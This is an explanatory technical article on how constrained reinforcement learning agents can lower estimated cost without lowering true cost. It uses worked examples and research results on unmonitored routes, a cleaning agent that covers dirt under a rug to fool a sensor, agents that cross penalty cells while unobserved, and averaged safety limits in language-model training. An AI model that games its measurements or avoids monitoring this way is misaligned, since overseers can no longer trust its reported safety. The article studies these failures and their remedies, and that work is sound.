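# How learned agents can game constraint estimates computed on their own state visits

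## Constraints measured on an agent's own experience

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some cost, such as collisions or harmful answers, under a limit. Nobody can determine an agent's long-run cost by reading its code, so training relies on an estimate. The data behind that estimate usually come from situations that the actions of the agent, or of an earlier version of it, led to. Training can therefore game the estimate, meaning lower it without lowering the true cost. This requires no intent, because optimisation favours policies with a low estimated cost, and some of those policies have a high true cost.

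A few terms come first. At each step the agent is in some state, s; for a delivery robot, that might be its position, its load and what its cameras show. It takes an action, a, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks actions. More exactly, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and in current systems a neural network usually computes it. A run of states and actions (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on) is a trajectory. Chance enters both through the policy and through the world's response to it, so one policy can produce many different trajectories, and its performance is an average over them:

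J_R(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ].

Here R is the reward, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to anything that comes later. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) uses γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now.

Safety is hard to specify through reward alone. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a designer subtracts a penalty for every collision, no formula converts the desired level of safety into the right penalty size. The agent will be reckless if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large, and the designer can't check before training which will happen. Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty ignores safety during training, and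 they recommend specifying the safety limit directly.

The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, does exactly that. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.) Alongside the reward it has a cost, C(s, a), which adds up over a trajectory in the same way and has its own expected total, J_C(π). The problem, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it out, is to

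maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer chooses. In Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues built, the cost is 1 at any step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile vase or driving into a marked hazard, and 0 otherwise. J_C is then the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode.

The true cost, J_C(π), is the average cost the policy incurs in deployment. Training instead computes the estimated cost, Ĵ_C(π). The estimation gap is the true cost minus the estimated cost, so it is positive when the estimate is too low.

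### Which states enter the average

Expected cost looks like a property of trajectories, but it is also an average over states, and the second form is the more useful one here. Let P(s_t = s | π) be the probability that an agent following π is in state s at step t. The visitation distribution adds up these probabilities over all steps and discounts the later ones:

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π).

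The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to 1 across states, so d^π(s) is the share of its discounted time that the agent spends in s. (The limit d is a single number and shares nothing with d^π but the letter.) Now write out the expected cost and group the terms by state instead of by step:

J_C(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_s P(s_t = s | π) Σ_a π(a|s) C(s, a)

= 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) C(s, a).

The inner sum is the policy's average cost in state s, and the outer sum weights that cost by how often the policy visits s. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) derives the same identity, under which a limit of d on the total cost becomes a limit of (1 − γ)d on the average.

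The policy thus enters the formula in two places. A robot that drives more slowly over an icy bridge changes π(a|s) at the bridge, while a robot that takes another road changes d^π, and the bridge drops out of the sum. Both are good ways to lower the true cost, but they behave differently under optimisation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the constraint is linear in the visits but not in the policy. Doubling the time spent in a state, with the same behaviour there, doubles its contribution to the cost, but a small change of action early in a journey can change the rest of the route.

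When the agent gathers its own data, its state visits affect both J_C and the data used to estimate it. A state that the policy never enters adds nothing to J_C and produces no data, so the missing data doesn't matter while the policy stays fixed. But training changes the policy, and the old data may then contain little information about the states that now matter.

### A delivery robot with two routes

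In the example used for the rest of this discussion, a delivery robot chooses between two routes on every trip. Route A brings a reward of 1 and has no cost. Route B is quicker and brings a reward of 2, but one trip in 1,000 ends in an accident with a cost of 500. The limit is a cost of 0.1 per trip. Each trip involves a single decision, so discounting doesn't matter.

If the robot takes route B on a share p of its trips, then

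J_R = 1 + p and J_C = p × 500/1,000 = 0.5p.

Always taking B has a true cost of 0.5, five times the limit. The constraint 0.5p ≤ 0.1 allows B on at most 20 per cent of trips, which means at most one accident in every 5,000 trips on average. The best permitted policy takes B at exactly that rate and earns 1.2 per trip. Always taking A, the only fixed choice within the limit, earns 1. In CMDPs generally, a policy that randomises can beat every policy that does not, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows with a two-state problem.

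In the terms of the previous section, "on route B" is a state with an average cost of 0.5, and p is how often the robot visits it. The robot can't influence what happens once it is there, so it can control cost only by changing how often it visits.

### The training loop

The most widely used way to train under such a limit, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the method of Lagrange multipliers. It replaces the constrained problem with a single score,

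J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

in which the Lagrange multiplier λ, never negative, acts as a price on cost. The policy tries to make the score large. The price adjusts until the limit holds. In practice the training program repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current policy and collects trajectories.
2. It computes the estimated cost, Ĵ_C(π), in the simplest case by averaging the cost of those trajectories.
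3. It adjusts the price by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_C(π) − d)), where α sets the size of the step. The price rises when the estimate exceeds the limit and falls when it does not.
4. It updates the policy to earn more of the combined reward R − λC, and returns to the first step.

Girstl and colleagues use this rule for λ, with the cost of the latest episode as the estimate.

Suppose the robot's program knew the true costs, used α = 1, and could switch fully to the better route in each round. At λ = 0, route B is worth 1 more than route A, so the robot takes B. B's cost of 0.5 is 0.4 over the limit, which raises λ by 0.4 a round. The penalty on accidents reduces B's advantage to 1 − 0.5λ, and the robot switches to A once λ passes 2. A's cost of 0 is 0.1 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 a round until B is the better route again. One round on B raises λ as much as four rounds on A lower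 it. In the long run, the robot therefore takes B in one round in five, exactly the 20 per cent that the limit allows.

No fixed value of λ would have produced that mix. At λ = 2, every share of route B scores 1.2, including the shares that break the limit. The right behaviour comes from changes in λ, which depend only on the estimated cost.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the whole loop as a feedback controller that measures the cost, compares it with the limit, and adjusts the multiplier λ, after which the policy responds. The ordinary rule for λ adds up past violations, so it reacts late and overshoots. In one of the paper's tasks, in which a four-legged robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200, cost and λ swung up and down throughout training. Making λ also respond to the current violation and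 its rate of change damped the swings. However, this method assumes that the cost is measured accurately. In the paper's equations the controller receives J_C itself, whereas a training program has only the estimate Ĵ_C.

The theory makes a similar assumption. Girstl and colleagues cite a guarantee that, in the limit of infinite data, the method converges to the best permitted policy. This guarantee applies to the end of training, but Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many CMDP algorithms may violate the constraint before then.

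*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same loop to language models, treating the user's prompt as the state and the model's response as the action. A reward model, trained on human comparisons, scores how helpful a response is. A separate cost model, trained on data from crowdworkers who checked responses against 14 categories of harm, gives harmful responses scores above zero and harmless ones scores below zero. Ideally every response would score below zero, but reinforcement learning does not easily guarantee anything about all possible responses. The paper therefore limits the average score, to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the two later rounds. During training, the multiplier λ is adjusted according to a moving average of the learned cost model's scores on the language model's own responses.

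### Why a cost error does more harm than a reward error

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in the cost estimate are more serious than errors in the reward estimate, although both enter the score in much the same way. A reward estimate can be far from the truth and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but the cost estimate is compared with an absolute limit. For any given policy, the optimal λ is infinite if the estimated cost is over the limit and zero if it is under, so a slight error near the limit can send λ in the wrong direction.

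The robot example shows this asymmetry. Suppose the program overrates route B's reward as 5. The price must now reach 8 before route A looks better, and the loop raises it that far because the measured cost stays over the limit until then. The robot still ends up on B in one round out of five. If the program instead underrated B so badly that A seemed better, the robot would lose some reward but break no limit.

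The loop has no similar protection against errors in the estimated cost. Suppose always taking B has an estimated cost of 0.2 but a true cost of 0.5. A round on B now raises λ by only 0.1 and a round on A still lowers it by 0.1, so the robot takes B every second round. The estimated cost averages exactly 0.1, as required, but the true cost averages 0.25. If the estimate for B is 0.05, λ stays at zero and the robot takes B on every trip, at five times the cost limit. An estimate that is too high does less harm, because it only makes the robot avoid B more than it needs to.

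In many systems, a learned function called the cost critic predicts future cost from a state and an action. The program uses these predictions both to steer the policy and to set λ, so bias in the critic can do damage in two ways. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) calls this bias "doubly important" for that reason. In its experiments, the bias was enough to keep the agent from learning safe policies, and known corrections did not fix it. The paper's method went back to setting λ from the real cost of each training episode, so λ reflects measured cost, although the critic still steers the policy.

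### Where the estimate comes from

Data are on-policy when the current policy produced them and off-policy when another policy did. On-policy data come from d^π itself, so they describe the right visits, and the loop can work well with them. Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that a Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, cut the average excess over the limit to 2.6 per cent of the unconstrained agent's excess, although reward fell to 24 per cent of that agent's reward. However, on-policy methods constantly need new experience, because each policy update makes the previous batch out of date.

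Off-policy methods need much less new experience because they reuse old experience. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) trace these methods' constraint violations partly to biased cost estimates. In the usual off-policy loop, written out in *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026), the algorithm samples past states from a replay buffer, and the cost critic predicts the cost the current policy would incur from each one. The average prediction then sets λ without being directly compared with the cost of a new episode.

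The extreme case is offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log collected by some behaviour policy, μ. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) allows for μ to be unknown and for the log to mix safe and unsafe trajectories. Off-policy learning in general is less exposed. As *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains, it normally assumes that the agent can keep adding new experience, which limits how far the data and the policy drift apart. An offline learner can't try an action that is missing from its log, even if it comes to prefer that action.

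Four kinds of cost estimate are common in this work. The first is a plain average of the costs that the current policy incurred on fresh trajectories, which leaves out any accident that happened not to occur. The second is an average over logged data, with each action or trajectory weighted by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the logging policy μ. These importance weights cannot make up for situations missing from the log. The third is a surrogate, such as the one in Achiam and colleagues' method, which evaluates a proposed policy on the states that the old policy visited and is accurate only while the two policies stay close. The fourth is a prediction from a learned cost critic, or from a cost model like the one in Dai and colleagues' work. It extends to states and actions that nobody has tried, but may be badly wrong there.

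## The difference between gaming an estimate and avoiding violations

Write Δ(π) for the estimation gap of a policy π, so that

Ĵ_C(π) = J_C(π) − Δ(π).

An update can therefore lower the estimated cost by lowering the true cost, widening the gap, or both. The training program computes only Ĵ_C, which can't be used to distinguish these cases. Gaming is selection for a large gap, in which the optimisation favours a policy for its low estimated cost even though its true cost is not low.

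Ordinary measurement error does not count as gaming. If a faulty counter subtracts the same amount from every policy's cost, all the estimates are wrong, but no policy gains an advantage over another. Gaming requires an estimate that understates some policies' costs more than others', and an optimiser that can move towards those policies. One way to check for gaming is to imagine the same training run with the true cost in place of the estimate. If that run would have chosen the same policy, the error did not affect the choice.

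The argument that training can produce gaming has three premises: the policy influences the data used to compute its own estimate, training rewards a low estimate, and the estimate can fall without the true cost falling. The third premise is the one to dispute, since the true and estimated costs would move together if the estimator were good enough.

### The case for measuring cost on the agent's own visits

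A serious objection to the whole worry is that the true cost is itself an average over the policy's own state visits, so the agent's own trajectories are the right place to measure it. If we added data from states the agent avoids, we would be estimating a different quantity.

The mathematics supports this for a policy fixed in advance. Run it for n fresh trajectories and record their total costs c_1, …, c_n. Each c_i has expectation J_C(π), so their average does too:

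E[Ĵ_C(π)] = (1/n) Σ_i E[c_i] = J_C(π).

The expected gap is zero for every policy, so no policy has a systematic advantage that optimisation could find.

The training loop adds some protection of its own. Under the update rule for the multiplier, each new λ is at least the old one plus α(Ĵ_C − d). Adding up that inequality over K rounds gives

(1/K) Σ_k (Ĵ_C(π_k) − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/(αK).

If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the average measured cost ends up within the limit. With fresh on-policy data, the average true cost does too. This guarantee covers the average over all rounds but not the last policy, which is usually the one people deploy.

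It also depends on λ staying bounded, and *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a two-action example in which it doesn't. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the limit is 0. The program sets λ from real costs but updates the policy with a learned cost model whose training data contained no unsafe events. The model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, so the policy picks the unsafe one. Real cost exceeds the limit by 1 in every round, so λ rises by α each time and keeps growing. This never changes the policy, because λ multiplies a predicted cost difference of zero. Measuring the agent's own cost correctly does not help here, because the policy update uses a different estimate.

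The objection therefore holds only when the policy is chosen independently of the data used to evaluate it, the data come from that policy rather than an older one, every cost is recorded, and conditions are the same in training and in use.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

Take two policies that each have a true cost of 0.5. Each estimate is off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, independently of the other, so both are unbiased. The program keeps the policy with the lower estimate. There are four equally likely outcomes:

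| First estimate | Second estimate | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lower of the two estimates averages 0.45, but the true value for that policy is still 0.5. The selected policy therefore has an average gap of 0.05 between its estimate and its true value, although neither policy had an expected gap before the selection.

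More candidates make this worse. With n policies, the lowest estimate is 0.6 only if all n come out high, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, so its average is 0.4 + 0.2/2ⁿ. For ten policies that is 0.4002, which makes the average gap between the lowest estimate and the true value almost as large as the largest possible error. If the limit is 0.45, a single policy, measured once, passes half the time. Among ten policies, at least one passes with probability 99.9 per cent, even though all ten break the limit. Developers make this kind of selection whenever they train several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best safety figures.

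The effect is usually called the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists two other names from the study of managerial decisions, "post-decision surprise" and "the optimizer's curse". *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, defines the curse of the selected option as its estimate minus its true mean, and distinguishes it from regret, the loss from picking an inferior option. In the example, regret is zero because both policies have the same cost. The error is then harmless to someone who only wants the better policy, but not under a constraint, because the program compares the estimate with a limit.

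Measuring the chosen policy again on data not used to choose it is enough to correct for pure noise. The new estimate averages 0.5. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* does this by withholding the test cases' outcomes from the optimiser.

A second measurement helps less when both measurements share a bias. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study a common procedure in which analysts fit a model to past data, use it to find a better decision rule, and then use a model to predict the improvement. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that reported such gains, 53 evaluated them this way. Some papers split the data and trained one model to choose the rule and another to evaluate it. That removes noise that only one model has. But if both models are too simple in the same way, or if the fitting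 method pulls both towards zero where data are thin, a rule that exploits the first model's error will also look good in the second.

Bastani and colleagues tested this on a simulation of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment rule could beat a random one. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent, within the range of 22 to 75 per cent in published work on the problem. The published rules may still be good, and Bastani and colleagues note that one of the teams they criticised has since established real gains using estimates that don't rely on a predictive model. But the simulation undermines the earlier evidence for the rules, because the method would have produced large estimated gains even if they were no better than random.

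Old data cause a different problem. Suppose the delivery robot's log dates from a period when it took route B on 2 per cent of trips. The log's average cost is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 per trip, which would be 0.49 too low if the program used it for a policy that always takes B. Even fresh data can give a wrong estimate if conditions change. If ice makes accidents on route B five times as common in winter, a policy with a measured cost of 0.5 in summer has a winter cost of 2.5.

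### Applying the definition to the robot

Suppose the robot moves all its trips from route B to route A. The true and estimated costs both fall from 0.5 to 0, so the gap between them stays at zero. The constraint is meant to produce this change in state visits, though the change may look suspicious because it also alters the data used to evaluate the robot.

A policy can avoid violations without doing anything useful and still not be gaming the constraint estimate. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods for training agents to reach a goal at low cost without entering unsafe states. Several rival methods often reduce cost by staying in safe but unproductive places and never finishing the task. Their true cost is low, and a designer can see the failure in the reward.

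The example can be extended with a route C that has the same reward and accident rate as B but no cameras, where the operator learns of accidents only from cameras. Moving from B to C leaves the true cost at 0.5 but lowers the estimate to 0. Training on true costs would not have favored either route, so this is gaming. Repeated measurement would expose the lucky policy of the last section but not this gaming, because even a million new trips on route C would produce a recorded cost of 0.

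The operator set the limit to prevent accidents, so the constraint is worth enforcing only if J_C represents all accidents, recorded or not. Applying the limit only to recorded accidents would make the gap zero, but it would not serve the operator's purpose.

Under this definition, a policy picked for a lucky sample also counts as gaming, because it passes due to the gap between its estimated and true violations. The selection exploits a weakness in the measurement, even though the policy itself does not. This difference matters mainly for the remedy, since testing again on a fresh sample would reveal that the policy was lucky but would still miss violations on a road without cameras.

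### A cleaning robot that covers dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an environment in which an agent can either remove dirt or hide it. The environment is a grid of 25 cells with four units of dirt and one bin. The agent can move, vacuum, or put a rug over dirt. It can carry only one unit at a time and has to take it to the bin. A simple sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered, so the score starts at 20 and reaches 24 when no dirt is visible. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

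The sensor barely distinguished between two hand-written policies. Over 20 random layouts, a policy that covered all dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing, while one that always used the bin scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average.

Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor score for 500 episodes of 40 steps each, on one fixed layout. The final policy scored 23, using the rug twice and delivering nothing. The agent games a reward here, but the same example works with costs. If the true cost is the number of undelivered units and the estimated cost is the number of visibly dirty cells, the true cost is 4 and the estimate is 1, a gap of 3.

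The proposed remedy keeps the sensor score and adds a penalty of 2 each time the agent covers dirt, and another 2 if it ends an episode holding undelivered dirt. After 800 episodes the new policy also scored 23, but it delivered two units and never used the rug. The true cost was 2 and the gap was 1.

Osei also proves that for every episode in this world,

rise in sensor score = deliveries + penalised events.

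Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must end up under a rug, in the bin, or in the agent's grip. Dirt that ends up under a rug or in the grip is penalised, so the number of penalised events equals the gap between the rise in score and the number of deliveries. If a program ended every episode after K penalised events, this gap could never exceed K. The experiment used the softer penalty and did not test this hard cap.

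There are reasons to read the result cautiously. Osei's check of the identity lists a rise of 2 for the first agent and 3 for the second, although both finished at 23 on what the paper describes as a single fixed layout. The paper also says the second agent abandoned no dirt, yet it records one penalised event for that agent, which must be a unit picked up and never delivered. More important, the penalty was not the only difference in the second agent's training, because half of every batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, those demonstrations gradually dropped out of memory, and performance then fell back towards that of the unconstrained agent.

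The remedy also needs information that the sensor does not provide. To penalise the rug, the program has to detect every use of it, and Osei had to know both tricks to write the penalty. This information is easy to get in a simulator, but on a road without cameras, the problem is that it is missing.

### Costs that occur but go unrecorded

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalises feedback that exists but does not always reach the agent. The environment produces a reward at every step, and a monitor with its own states and actions determines whether the agent receives that reward or a blank, written ⊥. The agent's task is to maximise all the rewards, including those it never receives. The paper's example is a household robot that spills water while the owner is out. The spill is just as bad as it would be with the owner at home, so the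 robot does not do better by avoiding the owner or breaking a sensor. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the same framework applies to constraints.

Whether an agent games the estimate depends largely on how its algorithm fills in rewards the agent doesn't see. In one test, an agent crosses a grid of nine cells to reach a goal worth 1. Some cells carry a penalty of 10. The agent sees its reward only on steps when it chooses to be monitored, at a penalty of 0.2 per step. When the algorithm treated unseen rewards as zero, the agent learned to cross the penalty cells unmonitored and to choose monitoring only when a positive reward was due. Another algorithm replaced each unseen reward with the average of the rewards seen earlier for the same action in the same place. With that algorithm, the agent learned to avoid the penalty cells and to stop choosing monitoring. This works only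 if every reward is visible at least some of the time.

When some rewards are never visible, an agent can't learn from experience which policy is best. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, propose pessimism. Of all the worlds that fit what it can observe, the agent assumes the one with the lowest hidden rewards and picks the best policy for that world. In their example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. It should therefore assume that left leads to a snake and go up, even if the chest is really there.

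Pessimism would assign every trip on route C the highest possible cost, 500. A limit of 0.1 then allows the route on 0.1/500 of trips, or one in 5,000. This removes the incentive to seek out roads without cameras, but it also prevents most use of a camera-free road that happens to be safe.

Pessimism also discourages the agent from finding out whether a reward is visible after all, and optimism doesn't solve this. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one far away, where the agent sees a coin's value only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are valuable, so it skips the button and takes the nearer one. It sees no reward, so its assumption never changes and it repeats the choice. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate two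 kinds of episode. In some, the program rewards the agent only for revealing rewards it has not yet seen. In the others, the agent pursues the task and assumes the worst about rewards that are still hidden.

They tested this on a grid where certain cells carry a penalty of 10 that no monitor shows. Their agent learned to avoid those cells, even when the monitor showed the remaining rewards only 5 per cent of the time. The best earlier algorithm kept visiting them because nothing corrected its random initial guesses. The new method did better on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. The grid favours pessimistic agents, though, because the hidden penalty was the worst value possible, so the worst-case guess was correct.

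A less drastic option is to have a neural network infer hidden rewards from similar visible ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where only one half was monitored. The robot watered plants equally well in both halves. They then added cacti, which watering harms, to the unmonitored half only. The network had never received a penalty for watering a cactus, and the robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants in that half.

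To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points and optimised the policy to maximise the lowest reward predicted by a small random sample of them. In a version where the robot could learn about cacti in the monitored half but met unfamiliar plants in the other, the cautious policies watered the unfamiliar plants up to five times less often and ordinary plants slightly more. This caution depends on disagreement among the models, so if they all made the same mistake about a plant, the method would not make the robot more careful with it.

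All of these methods assume that the monitor shows either the true reward or a blank. Osei's sensor breaks that assumption because it counts a covered cell as clean, which gives a wrong value instead of a blank. The operator's log does the same if it records a cost of 0 for a trip that nobody filmed. Pessimism about missing values can help only if the data show which values are missing.

### Learners that change their own inputs

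The first premise, that a policy influences the data used to evaluate it, also holds for systems not designed to influence anything. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better, or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

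Such a shift is not in itself gaming. A good collision alarm also changes its own data, because drivers who heed it have fewer near misses, and the true cost falls along with the estimate. Whether the recommender's shift is gaming depends on which users the true cost covers. Suppose the recommender has a limit on complaints, and the users who complain most leave. J_C has really fallen if it covers only those who remain, but if the limit was meant to protect everyone who was there at the start, the estimate leaves out the harm to those who left.

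Krueger and colleagues devised small tests of whether a learning algorithm will exploit this kind of influence. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next. The designers set the discount factor to zero, so only the current reward counts and an agent that learns as intended will defect. An agent that cooperates has learned to give up current reward to improve its own future inputs.

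Simple learners almost always passed. With the same reward and discount factor, many failed under population-based training, a common method that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth. A learner that has been cooperating is in a better state when it is scored, so the method tends to copy it. Larger populations and more frequent copying made failures more common. Results were similar in a related test, in which a predictor could make one quantity less variable by mispredicting another.

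Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, failed even without a population. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the agent's own state visits. The agent mostly repeats its last action, so its data about defecting come largely from rounds after a defection, where defecting earns −0.5, and its data about cooperating come largely from rounds after cooperation, where cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better by 0.5 when the two actions are compared from the same state, but they can look about equally good in the agent's own data.

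The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next learner's state rather than its own, so it gains no advantage in the scoring. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple learners, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some cases with ten learners and copying after every step.

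Context swapping was not effective in a larger simulation of news recommendation, where each article shown increased a user's interest in its topic and affected how likely similar users were to return. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, and it changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. It caused more of this shift than ordinary training only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent, and below that level it caused less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that other remedies are needed in this environment.

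## Average limits that leave room for unsafe cases

A limit can fail to prevent harm even when the estimation gap is zero. J_C is an average over steps, trajectories or prompts, so an agent can meet the limit by changing its behaviour in safe cases and leaving the unsafe ones as they were. Training on the true cost would choose the same policy, so this is not gaming the estimate as defined above. The problem is what the limit covers, as it was when the operator limited only recorded accidents. But if the operator wants few violations, or few unsafe answers, the average is only a proxy for that number, and training can lower the average without lowering the number.

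### Idle steps

An agent can lower its average cost per step by standing still. If a violation costs 1, an agent with one violation in 10 steps has an average cost of 0.1. Standing still for another 90 steps lowers the average to 0.01, although the violation still happens. The total cost remains 1, so the idle steps don't help the agent meet a limit on the total. Researchers use both kinds of limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists mean-valued constraints beside discounted totals, and *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines cumulative constraints as limits on the sum or the mean of a cost.

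A limit on total violations protects less when later violations are discounted. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 90 idle steps before a violation multiply its contribution to the total by 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.4, while idle steps after it have no effect. An agent can therefore lower the total by postponing the harm.

A design that gives each safe step a small credit avoids dilution only if episodes have a fixed length. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step below δ. In an episode of T + 1 steps, they subtract δ/(T + 1) from the cost of every step, so a safe step costs −δ/(T + 1) and an unsafe one costs 1 − δ/(T + 1). The subtracted amounts total δ, so without discounting, an expected total cost of at most zero means an average of at most δ unsafe steps per episode.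 The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed this average, so it is also at most δ.

With 500 steps and δ = 0.05, the credit is 0.0001 per step. If the agent could extend the episode to 5,000 steps at the same credit per step, the limit would allow 0.5 unsafe steps per episode.

Limiting the average number of unsafe steps per episode is not equivalent to limiting the probability of an unsafe episode, even when episode length is fixed. Suppose one episode in 100 contains 50 unsafe steps and the rest contain none. The average is 0.5, ten times a limit of 0.05, but the probability of an unsafe episode is 0.01, which is within a limit of 0.05. Mestres and colleagues still used a smoothed version of the average in their robot experiments, because limiting the probability directly tended to stall learning. They suggest the signal from the probability limit may be too sparse.

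### Harmless answers that offset harmful ones

In Safety Gym a safe step costs 0, so adding safe steps can't lower the total. The cost model of Dai and colleagues instead scores harmless answers below zero, so they can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a language model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, but the second answer is unsafe.

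The average creates no particular incentive to fix that second answer. Cutting its cost from 5 to 0 lowers the average by 2.5, but so does moving the harmless answer from −10 to −15, perhaps by making it more cautious than it needs to be. Because the average is already within the limit, the multiplier λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness.

Peng and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. They chose three sets of training prompts on which its average cost was above zero, close to zero and below zero. On the below-zero set, the model met the limit from the start, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe according to the cost model. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. In one test, about a third of each batch of 128 answers was still unsafe in the last steps of training.

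Peng and colleagues' alternative, rectified policy optimisation, replaces the cost C of each answer with max(C, 0). In the two-prompt example, the average becomes (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. It stays at 2.5 if the harmless answer's cost drops from −10 to −100, and falls only if the harmful answer's cost falls. The rectified average is zero only if every answer the model can give has a cost of zero or less. Peng and colleagues prove that requiring it to be zero is equivalent to limiting each answer separately.

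In training, the program splits each batch into safe and unsafe answers. Safe answers affect the policy only through their helpfulness, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty on cost, weighted by λ. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), so unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, it never falls. Peng and colleagues cap it, at 15 for Alpaca-7B. Without a cap it would probably grow forever, because a typical language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so this average never reaches zero. In practice, the method applies a heavy penalty rather than a strict limit.

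The main comparison uses two starting models, Alpaca-7B and a version of Llama3.2-3B trained on example instructions. Safe RLHF, from Dai and colleagues, and SACPO both use the average limit. SACPO trains directly on preference data, first for helpfulness and then for safety.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
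| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Llama3.2-3B after Safe RLHF is the clearest case of safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in the average. Its average cost is far below zero, yet 23 per cent of its answers are unsafe by the same cost model. With SACPO, that model fails differently, because the average itself is over the limit. The rectified method raised the share of safe answers without making either model less helpful, whereas Safe RLHF made both slightly less helpful.

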